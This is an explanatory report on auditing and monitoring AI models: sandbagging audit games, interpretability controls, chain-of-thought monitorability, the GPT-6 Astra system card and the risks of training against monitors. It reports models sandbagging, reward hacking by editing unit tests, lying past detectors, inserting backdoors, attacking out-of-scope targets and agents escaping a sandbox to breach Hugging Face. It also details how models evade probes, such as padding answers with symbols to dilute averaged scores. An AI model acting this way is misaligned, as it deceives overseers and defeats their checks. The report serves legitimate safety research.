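An audit can completely miss a narrower problem. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to favour a particular party only under a certain condition. Five fixed prompting techniques never detected the loyalty, even when the auditors knew the condition. Detection rose modestly once they knew whom the model favoured, but an auditor of a new model would not have that information. The techniques also found nothing in models without the training, so they had perfect specificity but gave no information, because the result was the same for loyal and ordinary models.

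### Games about sandbagging

Sandbagging is especially hard to detect because its only symptom may be a low score, which a weak model would also get without sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set two teams against each other. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the red team prove that these two models could do better on those tests. The other three performed normally, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to arouse suspicion.

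The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and labelling all three benign models as sandbaggers. In a second phase, the team could also train the models. It then found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score it would have got by labelling every model a sandbagger.

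Training was much better at removing sandbagging. After training on a single correct answer from the relevant test, both sandbaggers showed their full ability. Some benign models also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. But a developer checking whether a model is below a capability threshold can train it on correct answers and use the higher score, whether or not the model was sandbagging.

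This method also has limits. Taylor and colleagues caution that an ability locked behind a password may be easier to bring out than one that a model withholds strategically. Their tests had clear right answers, which many dangerous tasks lack. They also had too few models, and only one blue team, to estimate how often their methods would detect sandbagging in general.

The number of wrongly accused models matters because evaluators could otherwise make a method look more sensitive just by having it flag more models. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read a model's answers and had to either describe the model's hidden quirk or conclude that it had none. Under two of the prompts tested, the auditor cleared an ordinary Llama model in only about half of its attempts. When the prompt forbade the model from denying that it had goals, the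 auditor rarely cleared a model without a quirk.

The same experiment shows how knowledge of the answer can leak into a blind test. Its auditor described the planted quirk at least partly correctly in 78% of attempts on "student" models, which the researchers had made by distillation, compared with 38% of attempts on the models in which they had originally planted it. But the researchers had used their knowledge of the quirk to select the version of each student that confessed most readily. Nobody auditing a new model could do this, so 78% is probably too high an estimate for real use.

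### Checks on interpretability tools

An interpretability tool can produce a convincing picture of a model's internals without detecting anything relevant, so it needs controls. One control is to test the tool where there is nothing to find. A linear probe trained to detect deception from 8,000 activations can almost always separate 500 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random, so its accuracy on those examples is not evidence that it can detect deception. Researchers can train the probe again with shuffled labels and compare the two versions on new examples. If the shuffled version does just as well, the original has not learned to detect deception.

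A tool should also beat a simpler method. In AuditBench, the simpler method was ordinary chat, and most of the interpretability tools added little to it. On the model versions easiest to audit, the five tools raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On versions with the stronger training against confessing, they reduced it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that noisy tools can distract an investigator from more productive questions. An investigator may also fail to use good evidence. One tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems in a model that secretly cheated on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

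Researchers also need to test a tool on data unlike its training data. The sandbagging game did this well because the red team could choose habits that the blue team had not prepared for. The probes detected deception in one sandbagger across many tasks and did better than the behavioural methods. But they gave false alarms on benign models with distracting habits, and the blue team struggled to tell which readings to trust.

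A third check is to test whether what the tool found causes the behavior. Suppose a tool identifies a pattern of activations as the model's intention to deceive. Researchers can suppress the pattern and see whether the model stops deceiving, then compare the effect of an equally large change in a random direction. If only suppressing the pattern affects deception, the tool has probably found something the model uses to deceive. If neither change does, the pattern may only accompany deception, or the model may have another way to deceive.

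An intervention can also create the behaviour researchers are looking for. In AuditBench, one tool altered models' activations to make the models more honest, but they often falsely confessed to misbehaviour. The investigator then followed false leads and succeeded 22.3% of the time, compared with 35.5% when it used ordinary chat.

Even a tool that passes all of these checks may miss a problem. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the main reasons in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025). He argues that present tools explain only part of what happens inside a model. Researchers have no complete list of the model's concepts to check their findings against, so they can't tell whether the unexplained part contains something important. These limits matter because many people hope interpretability will succeed where behavioural tests fail,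 since a deceptive model can fake its behaviour but may not be able to fake its internals. Finding a deceptive mechanism can be strong evidence that it exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

He recommends interpretability as one layer among several, and he doesn't conclude that behavioural tests are reliable either. The sandbagging game gives this view some support, because the probes detected deception that wasn't clear from the transcripts. AuditBench gives it less support. The investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with an interpretability tool and in one run with ordinary chat, but in 15 runs with each of two behavioural tools. The case for an extra layer depends on whether it catches problems that the other layers miss, and evaluators can count these in a positive control.

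### Measuring monitorability

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought needs the same kind of check. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues for OpenAI, presents tests that measure how well a monitor can predict a property of a model's behaviour. These tests require knowing the right answer independently of the monitor, which is difficult, and the paper uses three kinds of evaluation to obtain it.

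- In an *intervention* evaluation, researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- In a *process* evaluation, they use problems that have only a few known methods of solution. If the model answers correctly, it almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor should find evidence of it.
- In an *outcome-property* evaluation, they can check some fact about the result. If a coding task is impossible but the model's code passes the tests, the model must have cheated.

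A model may choose the suggested answer even without the hint, so the researchers have to estimate how often the hint caused the choice. Suppose the model chooses that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. If the hint never stops the model from choosing that answer, the hint must have caused at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or about 71% of the matching answers. A monitor gets the maximum sensitivity score if it attributes at least that share to the hint. To measure false alarms, the researchers also tell the monitor that there was a hint when there wasn't one.

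The main measure, called g-mean², is sensitivity (the true positive rate) multiplied by specificity (the true negative rate). A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't change just because one model misbehaves less often than another, so researchers can use it to compare models. But two monitors with the same score can miss very different amounts of misbehaviour, which is the difference that matters most for false assurance. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.6 and perfect specificity scores 0.6 and misses 40% of the misbehaviour, while one with perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 0.6 gets the same score but misses none. Guan and colleagues agree that sensitivity matters most in safety-critical uses, provided there aren't too many false alarms.

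OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises results from 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Most leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains of thought generally made monitoring easier. A monitor given only the chain of thought did much better than one given only actions and final answers. In two large training runs, reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability.

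The researchers also ran a positive control on the measure itself by training some models in ways intended to make their reasoning less informative. The scores fell as expected, but these were simple attempts, so the measure could still miss a subtler loss. The method also needs examples of the behaviour in question. As models misbehave less often in tests, researchers have fewer examples for checking whether a monitor would catch such behaviour.

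### GPT-6 Astra

Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that monitorability had fallen substantially. In tests that didn't encourage hiding, Astra's chain of thought was less informative than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes this mainly to Astra writing less before it acts. A monitor that saw everything also generally did worse with Astra, although one that saw only actions did better. Part of that improvement came from a test in which both models leaked confidential figures and Astra hid them less skilfully, so that part isn't evidence of better intentions.

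OpenAI and UK AISI also measured abilities that could help a model evade a monitor. OpenAI then told the models to deliberately underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and to avoid detection.

| Measurement | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its own chain of thought, OpenAI's test (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 60.9% | 16.1% |
| Followed such instructions, UK AISI's test | 93% | 48% |
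| Mathematics solved half the time without written reasoning, in human working time | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers that a sandbagging monitor caught from the chain of thought | under 11% | nearly 100% |

UK AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate Astra's figure. The sandbagging result is more worrying for capability tests. When it followed the instruction to sandbag, Astra lowered its score from 84.8% to 68.9%, and the monitor missed most of the sandbagged answers. On a software engineering test, the monitor missed all of them. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which covers actions as well as reasoning, caught almost no sandbagging on WMDP by either model, whether or not the model was told to hide it. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable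 to catch it reliably".

These were mostly adversarial tests, in which OpenAI told Astra to misbehave, to hide the misbehaviour or both. They are evidence that Astra can evade some monitors, but not that it does so on its own initiative. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on WMDP and mentioned the monitor, but did not tell it to hide the sandbagging, it did not hide it. In sabotage tests, a specialised monitor that saw the full record caught nearly all of the sabotage.

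OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When the researchers mentioned this monitor without asking Astra to evade it, the monitor caught substantially fewer, which is harder to explain as Astra simply following instructions. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught them all.

OpenAI also found that Astra could make its reasoning less monitorable on request. If a future model did this only outside tests, its monitorability score would lead researchers to overestimate how well they could monitor it. A developer can rely less on the monitor by training the model to do its best on a capability test, but that won't reveal how the model would choose to behave.

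### Models that recognise the test

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by looking for it in a model's chain of thought. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, given its high rates of awareness and a testing period of only three days.

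Evaluation awareness can also make a positive result ambiguous. In UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it more explicitly. Astra often considered whether the exercise was a simulation, and sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in it. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is weaker evidence about what it would do to a real system. UK AISI is running further experiments on this, and notes that models from other companies had wrongly described real environments as simulated before taking such actions.

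More realistic tests make models less likely to recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work and had the models Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn. Astra showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. When another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and Sol 73. When OpenAI excluded cases in which either model had expressed awareness, Astra's rate of these flags was still about 57% lower than Sol's.

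That is useful evidence that awareness does not explain the whole difference. But the exclusion works only if a model that recognises a test writes this in its reasoning, and Astra writes less of its reasoning than Sol. Finding no evaluation awareness in a chain of thought is itself a negative result, which researchers could check with a positive control. They could tell a model outright that it is in a test, then count how often a monitor finds that knowledge in its reasoning.

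### Are planted problems easier to find?

All of these controls use problems that researchers created and therefore understand. Real problems may arise gradually from many parts of training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training on a narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, which could make their models easier to audit than models whose problems emerged more diffusely. If so, a method's success rate on planted problems overstates its sensitivity to real ones.

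*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79, in medical models with planted biases, between how often a model stated its bias in its outputs and how often an auditor without access to its internals discovered it. An auditor may therefore do well mainly on models that state their biases. A control that uses such models would overstate the method's sensitivity to a bias that a model never states.

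Planted problems may also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that chose to underperform for its own reasons might reveal its plan in its chain of thought, or might actively resist attempts to bring out its ability. Tests on planted problems could therefore underestimate or overestimate a tool's sensitivity to natural ones.

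Evaluators can still learn a lot from failures. If a method can't find a crude planted problem, they have little reason to trust it to find a similar problem that is better hidden. They can also plant each problem in several ways and rely on the lowest detection rate instead of the average. For AuditBench, this would mean giving more weight to the 22.2% detection rate than to the 86.6% rate. This is a sensible precaution, but a natural problem could be harder to find than any of the planted ones.

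A better test would use problems that arose by accident and that developers discovered in some other way. For instance, OpenAI could give auditors the sycophantic version of GPT-4o from April 2025, along with a version in which it had planted sycophancy of similar strength. The auditors would have to be people or models that had not heard of the incident. If they found the planted sycophancy much more often, this would suggest that planted problems are easier to find than accidental ones. Anthropic reports that one of its automated agents found behaviours described in its Claude 4 report that nobody had planted. Such tools can therefore find some unplanted problems, but this doesn't show how many they missed.

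Two independent teams could estimate their sensitivity, the share of real problems they find, by auditing the same model. If one team finds eight real problems and the other finds four of those eight, the second team's sensitivity is about 50%. The estimate will be too high if both teams miss the same difficult problems, as they might if they use similar tools.

OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face break-in is a partial example of a test on a natural problem. The company ran the record of the incident through its newer monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Staff would have had ample time to stop them. OpenAI also believes, from retrospective testing, that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the incident.

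The replay has an advantage over a planted problem, because nobody designed the agents' behaviour to be easy to find. But it is weaker evidence than a blind test, because OpenAI knew what had happened when it improved its monitoring and could have adjusted the monitor to find it, even unintentionally. A single incident also can't establish how often the monitor would catch other attacks. The time of the alert has to be judged alongside the number of false alarms, since a monitor that raises an alert every half hour would also have raised one in time, but staff would soon have learned to ignore it. The replay also doesn't show how the agents would have behaved if they had known about the new monitoring.

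A stronger test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen. OpenAI could stop changing the monitor and let an outside team mix records of these incidents with several thousand records of ordinary runs. The staff on duty would review the alerts without knowing which ones came from incidents, and the outside team would count the incidents they stopped and the harmless runs they interrupted.

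## Why keep monitoring tools out of the training signal, and how strictly?

A monitor that catches most planted problems can stop working if the developer then trains a model against it. If an alarm lowers the reward, the model can avoid the alarm by behaving well or by hiding bad behavior from the monitor, and it gets the same reward for either.

Suppose an agent cheats in 40 of every 100 runs, and a monitor catches 95% of the cheating without false alarms. It flags 38 runs, so only 2 of the 62 unflagged runs, or about 3%, involve cheating. The developer then trains the agent with a penalty for flagged runs, after which it cheats in 20 of every 100 runs, always in ways the monitor misses. Cheating has halved, but flags have fallen from 38 to zero, and 20% of the unflagged runs now involve cheating. A developer with no other evidence would conclude that the cheating had stopped.

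Benchmarks become unreliable for a similar reason when their questions get into the training data. A model may then score well either because it has learned the subject or because it has memorised the answers. Testers can fix this by writing new questions. Replacing a monitor is harder, because the model may have learned to keep all signs of cheating out of its written reasoning. A new monitor that reads the same reasoning would then miss it too.

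### OpenAI's coding experiments

The best-known evidence comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied reward hacking, where a model earns its reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. Agents received a small code repository and had to make it pass its unit tests, which are short programs that check whether other code works.

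While training what was then its most advanced model, OpenAI found that the agent had discovered two loopholes that worked in nearly every task. One let it exit before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip tests. The researchers could identify both hacks afterwards by searching for telltale code, so they could compare how well two monitors detected them. Both monitors were GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent, with the same instructions. One saw only the agent's actions and outputs, while the other also read its chain of thought.

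The action-only monitor caught 60% of the hacks, and the monitor that also read the reasoning caught 95%. The difference was largest for the early exit, where they caught 40% and 93%. The agent often stated its plan in its reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack". The second monitor also found hacks that worked only on particular problems, such as decompiling leftover files that contained the reference solution.

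Baker and colleagues then tested what happens when the monitor's verdict affects the reward. They trained a less advanced model on tasks that deliberately left it able to edit the unit tests, although its instructions forbade this. They counted a run as cheating if the code passed the edited tests but failed at least one of the original tests. This measure didn't depend on the monitor, but it missed other tricks, such as hard-coding the expected answers. The monitor in this experiment read only the chain of thought.

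Under ordinary training, the agent cheated more and more, and by the halfway point the monitor caught almost all of the cheating. The researchers then trained a second agent, rewarding it only when it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. This agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the first, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheating the monitor caught fell almost to zero. In one example, the agent reasoned about possible causes of a bug and which files to check, then edited a test to pass whatever the code did.

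The researchers also used the monitor to filter the first agent's solutions, without training the agent on the monitor's verdicts. The agent submitted solutions until the monitor accepted one, up to a limit of 32. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor produced more honest solutions than the filtered agent, without cheating more. After about a quarter of the training, it began to cheat much more, while the filtered agent's rate of accepted cheating stayed low. By the middle of training, the filtered agent often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts. A developer would notice that failure, whereas the monitor did not flag the other agent's cheating.

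A little training against the monitor therefore helped, but the researchers could tell when further training began to do harm only because they had a separate measure of cheating. Developers rarely have one for real tasks. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought and urges "extreme caution" even with light pressure. A company that wants to show users the reasoning can have a separate model summarise or clean it up, leaving the original unchanged.

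*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay reviewing this debate, reports Josh Levy's objection that the monitor couldn't see the agent's actions, so the agent could cheat openly as long as it kept its plan out of its reasoning. Levy argues that if the monitor had seen both the reasoning and the actions, solving the task honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating. Baker and colleagues agree that hacks this simple were possible only because the monitor couldn't see actions.

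An Anthropic experiment described in the same essay gives Levy's objection some support. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden backdoors into code while evading monitors. The model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors when the monitor saw only the final code, and to argue that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. When the researchers trained it against both monitors at once, it could not use its reasoning to insert backdoors more successfully without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning.

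### The strict rule

*The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) responds to OpenAI's results by proposing that developers may train an AI on its output, but never on the method that produced the output or the technique people use to analyse that method. Developers need the technique to find out when the model is misbehaving, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it. Mowshowitz quotes an earlier warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

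The main advantage of this rule is that a developer doesn't have to judge how much pressure is safe, a judgement that is easily biased. Penalising bad thoughts makes a model look better aligned, shorter reasoning is cheaper, and users like presentable reasoning. A company that wants these benefits has a motive to believe its own use of the monitor is harmless.

Despite his doubts about interpretability, Neel Nanda thinks researchers should explore training on model internals. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes him as saying that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and that he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals. Training on internals might also make some goals easier to specify, such as doing the right thing for the right reason.

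Bronson Schoen, another researcher, replied that the important thing is to keep a detector out of training. A developer that trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and one that trains on the chain of thought can still check the model's internals. But if a developer trains on the internals and then sees no bad behaviour, the model may have learned to hide the evidence there too. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many techniques, and that one may still work after training that breaks another.

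Schoen also expects companies to assume that a useful technique causes no obfuscation until someone shows that it does, which he calls an inverted burden of proof. A developer that trains on a monitor and then wants to rely on the monitor finding nothing should have to show, with positive controls, that it still works.

### How training changes what a probe reads

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, Taufeeque and colleagues examined how a model might learn to evade a probe. They used coding tasks in which the model could see the test case used to score it. In one version, a penalty on length meant that the model earned the most reward by hard-coding the expected result.

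Reinforcement learning for language models mostly uses policy gradients. For each sampled answer y, the training software computes an advantage A, which is higher if y earned more reward than comparable answers. It then changes the model's weights in proportion to

A × ∇ log π(y),

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to y, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. A penalty from a probe affects only A, which the software treats as a fixed number. The software never calculates how a change in the weights would alter the probe's reading. If the probe flags an answer, training makes that answer less likely, but it does not directly push the model to write the same answer with different activations.

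The model can still evade the probe indirectly. Taufeeque and colleagues use the term "obfuscated policy" for a model that has learned to write deceptive text that the probe misses even when the original model reads it. Some of these models described hard-coding as good engineering. Others put a hard-coded answer where it would earn the reward and then admitted doing so, or filled the text with noise. In a model with "obfuscated activations", the internal representation of the deception has changed so that the probe no longer detects it.

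The training used two penalties, which we can write as

total reward = task reward − λ × probe score − β × KL.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Raising λ increases the penalty for deception that the probe catches. Raising β discourages both hard-coding and elaborate excuses for it, because the honest original model rarely produced either. With both penalties high enough, all four models tested could learn honest policies that passed the tests as often as models trained with no incentive to cheat.

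Most worryingly for monitoring, general deception probes became worse at recognising hard-coded answers even during ordinary training with no probe penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues tested probes trained on examples from outside the coding task. They measured AUC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. As the models learned to hard-code, AUC fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. The share of responses that called hard-coding acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65%.

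General probes trained after the reinforcement learning also did badly, but a new probe trained on examples from the coding task identified hard-coding perfectly. The models still represented hard-coding internally, though no longer the way they represented deception in general. Adding a probe penalty did not increase this drift.

A probe can therefore lose accuracy even if developers keep it out of training, so they need to repeat the positive controls on the finished model either way. They can train a new probe only if they have labelled examples of the misbehaviour, which they won't have for a problem nobody has noticed.

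### Experiments with lies, harmful answers and hallucinations

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a lie detector less directly. Each of their roughly 65,000 examples paired a user's question about something in the model's instructions with a truthful answer and a lie. The detector, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, helped simulated human labellers choose between the two answers. A truthful answer was worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. The researchers then trained models on the resulting preferences.

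The reward is 2 for a lie the detector misses, −1 for a lie it catches, and 1 for a truthful answer. If the detector has sensitivity s and is equally likely to catch any lie, the average reward for lying is 2(1 − s) − s, or 2 − 3s, which is higher than the reward for telling the truth only if s is below one third. But models that learned by trying out their own answers lied more than 85% of the time once s fell below about 0.7. These models get direct feedback on which lies succeed, so they can learn to produce the kinds that the detector misses.

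With a detector sensitivity of 95%, one of these models lied in only 8% of its answers. Models trained on a fixed set of answers, which gave them less chance to explore, lied less than 25% of the time at realistic sensitivities. At a sensitivity of about 70%, a strong KL penalty kept the model mostly honest, but with a weak one it told undetected lies in about 90% of its answers.

The detector sometimes remained useful after training. One model, trained with the detector's sensitivity set at 57%, lied 93% of the time, and nearly all of its lies scored below the alarm threshold. Many of them still scored well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught more lies but raised more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend a sensitivity above 90%, limited exploration, a strong KL penalty and a separate held-out monitor. They caution that larger models may learn to evade a detector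 from fewer examples, and that developers may not be able to use such strong KL penalties in frontier training.

In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) tested a harder case by removing the safety training from three open models, then rewarding the models for harmful answers that a probe did not flag. The table shows how often harmful prompts led to answers that the probe missed, with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless answers.

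| Probe | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average score over the answer | 59% | 75% | 82% |
| Linear, highest score in the answer | 100% | 6% | 4% |
| Attention-based | 2% | 1% | 2% |

The 100% figure is misleading because that model's answers had become useless and received the lowest possible score for harmful content. In the other cases, the way the probe combined its readings mattered most. The models learned to add HTML tags and punctuation, which scored low and pulled down the average. For example, if ten words each score 0.9 and the model adds forty symbols that each score 0.1, the average falls from 0.9 to 0.26. The highest score stays at 0.9, so a probe that uses the highest score still flags the text. An attention-based probe, which learns how much weight to give each part of the text, also resisted this tactic.

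The researchers fed one trained model's answers back through the original model to separate the effects of changes in the text from those of changes in the activations. Changes in the text explained about 70% of the fall in the probe's sensitivity. The rest came from changes in the activations, although no gradient had passed through the probe. Gupta and Jenner describe the experiment as a stress test of the monitor, since developers would not normally reward the behaviour they were trying to detect. They also note that a probe might keep working because the training was too weak to defeat it.

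In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result. They used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact, in Google's open model Gemma 3 12B. When a probe flags a claim as probably false, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes score the retraction or correction, and that score is the model's training reward. Using probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having a stronger model check the claims by web search.

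During training, the scoring probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text, so the new model couldn't raise its reward by changing its own activations. It could still raise its reward by writing text that the probes scored incorrectly, so the reward also depended on whether the text was clear and on topic.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of this reduction, 35 percentage points came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later claims more accurate. Another 13 points came from resolving the flagged claims, and only 10 came from the trained model hallucinating less without help. Almost all of that 10-point improvement appears real, because the model made about as many factual claims as before, 63.4 per answer against 63.6.

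A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the results, so the 58% does not depend on the probes' own scores. But Gemini had also supplied the labels used to train the probes, so its grades and the probes' scores could share some errors. The scoring probes still identified good corrections when the researchers ran them on the trained model's own activations. Prasad and colleagues think the intended behaviour was easier for this model to learn than evading the probes, and they accept that more training could change that.

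### Why the results differ

The results depend largely on whether the model can easily find honest behaviour that earns a high reward. In the hallucination experiment it could, since it only had to correct a claim or admit it was wrong. Gupta and Jenner rewarded harmful answers, so good behaviour could never earn the full reward. In OpenAI's coding tasks, an honest solution could earn the full reward, but editing the tests was often easier, and the monitor couldn't see the edits.

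In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, honesty was easy but an undetected lie earned more reward, so the outcome depended on how many lies the detector caught and how freely the model could search for lies that the detector missed. The same reasoning explains why a larger detection penalty helped in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Honest code then earned more reward than hard-coding that the probe caught, while the KL penalty made it harder for the model to find a way to hide hard-coding from the probe.

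*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* (2026) presents a related framework that developers can apply before training. It divides the reward into a part that depends on the final output and a part that depends on the chain of thought. The two parts conflict when scoring well on the output requires reasoning that the other part penalises. In one example, a model must track a series of coin flips but loses reward for long reasoning, so it uses abbreviations that a reader can't interpret. The framework predicts that such conflicts reduce monitorability, that unrelated rewards leave it unchanged, and that rewards that support each other improve it. The experiments confirmed that conflict reduces monitorability.

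This makes some kinds of training on a monitor much safer than others, but developers may misjudge which kind they are doing. They can usually tell whether an honest solution exists but may not know how hard it is for the model to find. On difficult tasks, where developers most want help from a monitor, cheating is more likely to be the easier option.

### Keeping some monitors back

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed a rule that allows some training on a model's internals. A developer may train on certain measures of alignment but must keep others to check the result, and must not train on anything remotely similar to those. For example, a developer could use a probe as a reward if the developer had a sufficiently different way to check the model afterwards.

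It is hard to decide whether a held-out monitor is different enough from the one used in training. As with repeated tests, a second monitor adds little if it shares the first one's blind spots. Training against monitor A tends to leave the misbehaviour that A can't detect, so how well a held-out monitor B detects those cases matters much more than its overall sensitivity. Even if two monitors have different blind spots at first, both may lose accuracy when the developer trains against one of them.

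Gupta and Jenner's results show how hard it can be to guess which monitors will fail together. A model trained only against a linear probe that averaged its scores also evaded a more complex, nonlinear probe that did the same. It did not evade probes that used the highest score, even linear ones. Someone choosing a held-out monitor might reasonably have expected the nonlinear probe to be safer.

Training a new probe after the model has finished learning may not help either. Gupta and Jenner taught a model to evade a probe only when a prompt contained a secret trigger. They then trained a new probe of the same kind on the resulting model, using answers to prompts without the trigger. The new probe did only slightly better than the old one on answers to prompts with the trigger. It improved when triggered answers made up 5% of its training data, but in practice a developer would first have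 to discover the trigger.

Nanda expects a fresh probe to be more likely to work if developers train against one fixed probe than if they keep updating it during training. Repeated updates could teach the model to represent misbehaviour in ways that no simple probe can read. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that periodic updates made little difference to honesty in its experiments, so they may add this risk for little benefit.

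A developer can test whether training against monitor A also weakens monitor B by training a test model against A on tasks where cheating is easy to verify, then measuring how much of the remaining cheating B catches. If B catches little, it is a poor held-out monitor for A, even if it did well before the training. The result may not carry over to subtler misbehaviour, but it is better evidence of B's reliability than a difference in the monitors' designs.

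For chains of thought, the strict rule seems the better choice for now. All chain-of-thought monitors read the same text, so if a model stops writing down its plans, they all lose the evidence at once. People can also check the text by reading it, which they can't do with activations. Probes can differ in the layers they read, their training data and the way they combine scores, so a developer has more kinds of probe to keep out of training. Even so, it should train on a probe only after testing the ones it would keep out.

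The strict rule alone does not make the chain of thought trustworthy. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted by Mowshowitz, warns that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of its reasoning even without being trained to.

### Spillover from outputs to reasoning

Training a model only on its final outputs can also change its reasoning. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)*, Luke Marks, Jacob Drori and colleagues (2025) found that penalising some property of a model's output could suppress signs of that property in its chain of thought, which they called feedback spillover. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed out that the experiment used a single task, with a hack that required little or no reasoning. A model that has to reason about a hack to carry it out may be less able to keep the plan out of its chain of thought.

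*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* gives two explanations for why training a model to produce safe-looking output can also make its reasoning look safe, even when the monitor never sees that reasoning. First, the model may generalise from its output to its reasoning. Second, each word depends on the words before it, so safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely. When that output earns a reward, training reinforces both the output and the reasoning before it.

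The researchers propose a remedy for each cause. Their own summary, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, reports that these remedies improved monitorability in two of three settings, while the models did at least as well on the task as under ordinary training. The strict rule permits this kind of output training, so a developer can follow it exactly and still lose some of the evidence in the reasoning. OpenAI's earlier tests found no noticeable loss of monitorability over two large training runs, so spillover is not inevitable. But a developer can't assume that the reasoning is unaffected just because the graders never saw it.

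### Retraining until the monitor is quiet

A developer can select for models that pass a monitor without including the monitor's verdict in any reward. Suppose a monitor finds a problem in a finished model, and the developer changes the training and checks each new model until the monitor finds nothing. The developer has then used the monitor to choose among the models, even though none of them was trained on its verdict.

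Discarding models that fail a test usually creates much weaker pressure to get around it than rewarding models for passing. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an example by Matt MacDermott in which only 10% of a developer's training methods produce aligned models. An alignment test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but models can easily learn to get around it. If the developer rewards models for passing, they learn to pass whether or not they are aligned, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. If the developer instead tries methods at random and discards every model that fails, 9% of all models are aligned and pass, and another 9% are misaligned and pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

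That is a large improvement, but it depends on the share of methods that work. If only 1% produced aligned models, the chance would be 0.9 in 10.8, or about 8%. A long series of failures is evidence that the share is low, because thirty in a row would be about 12 times as likely if 1% of the methods worked as if 10% did. A developer that reports only the final pass leaves out this evidence.

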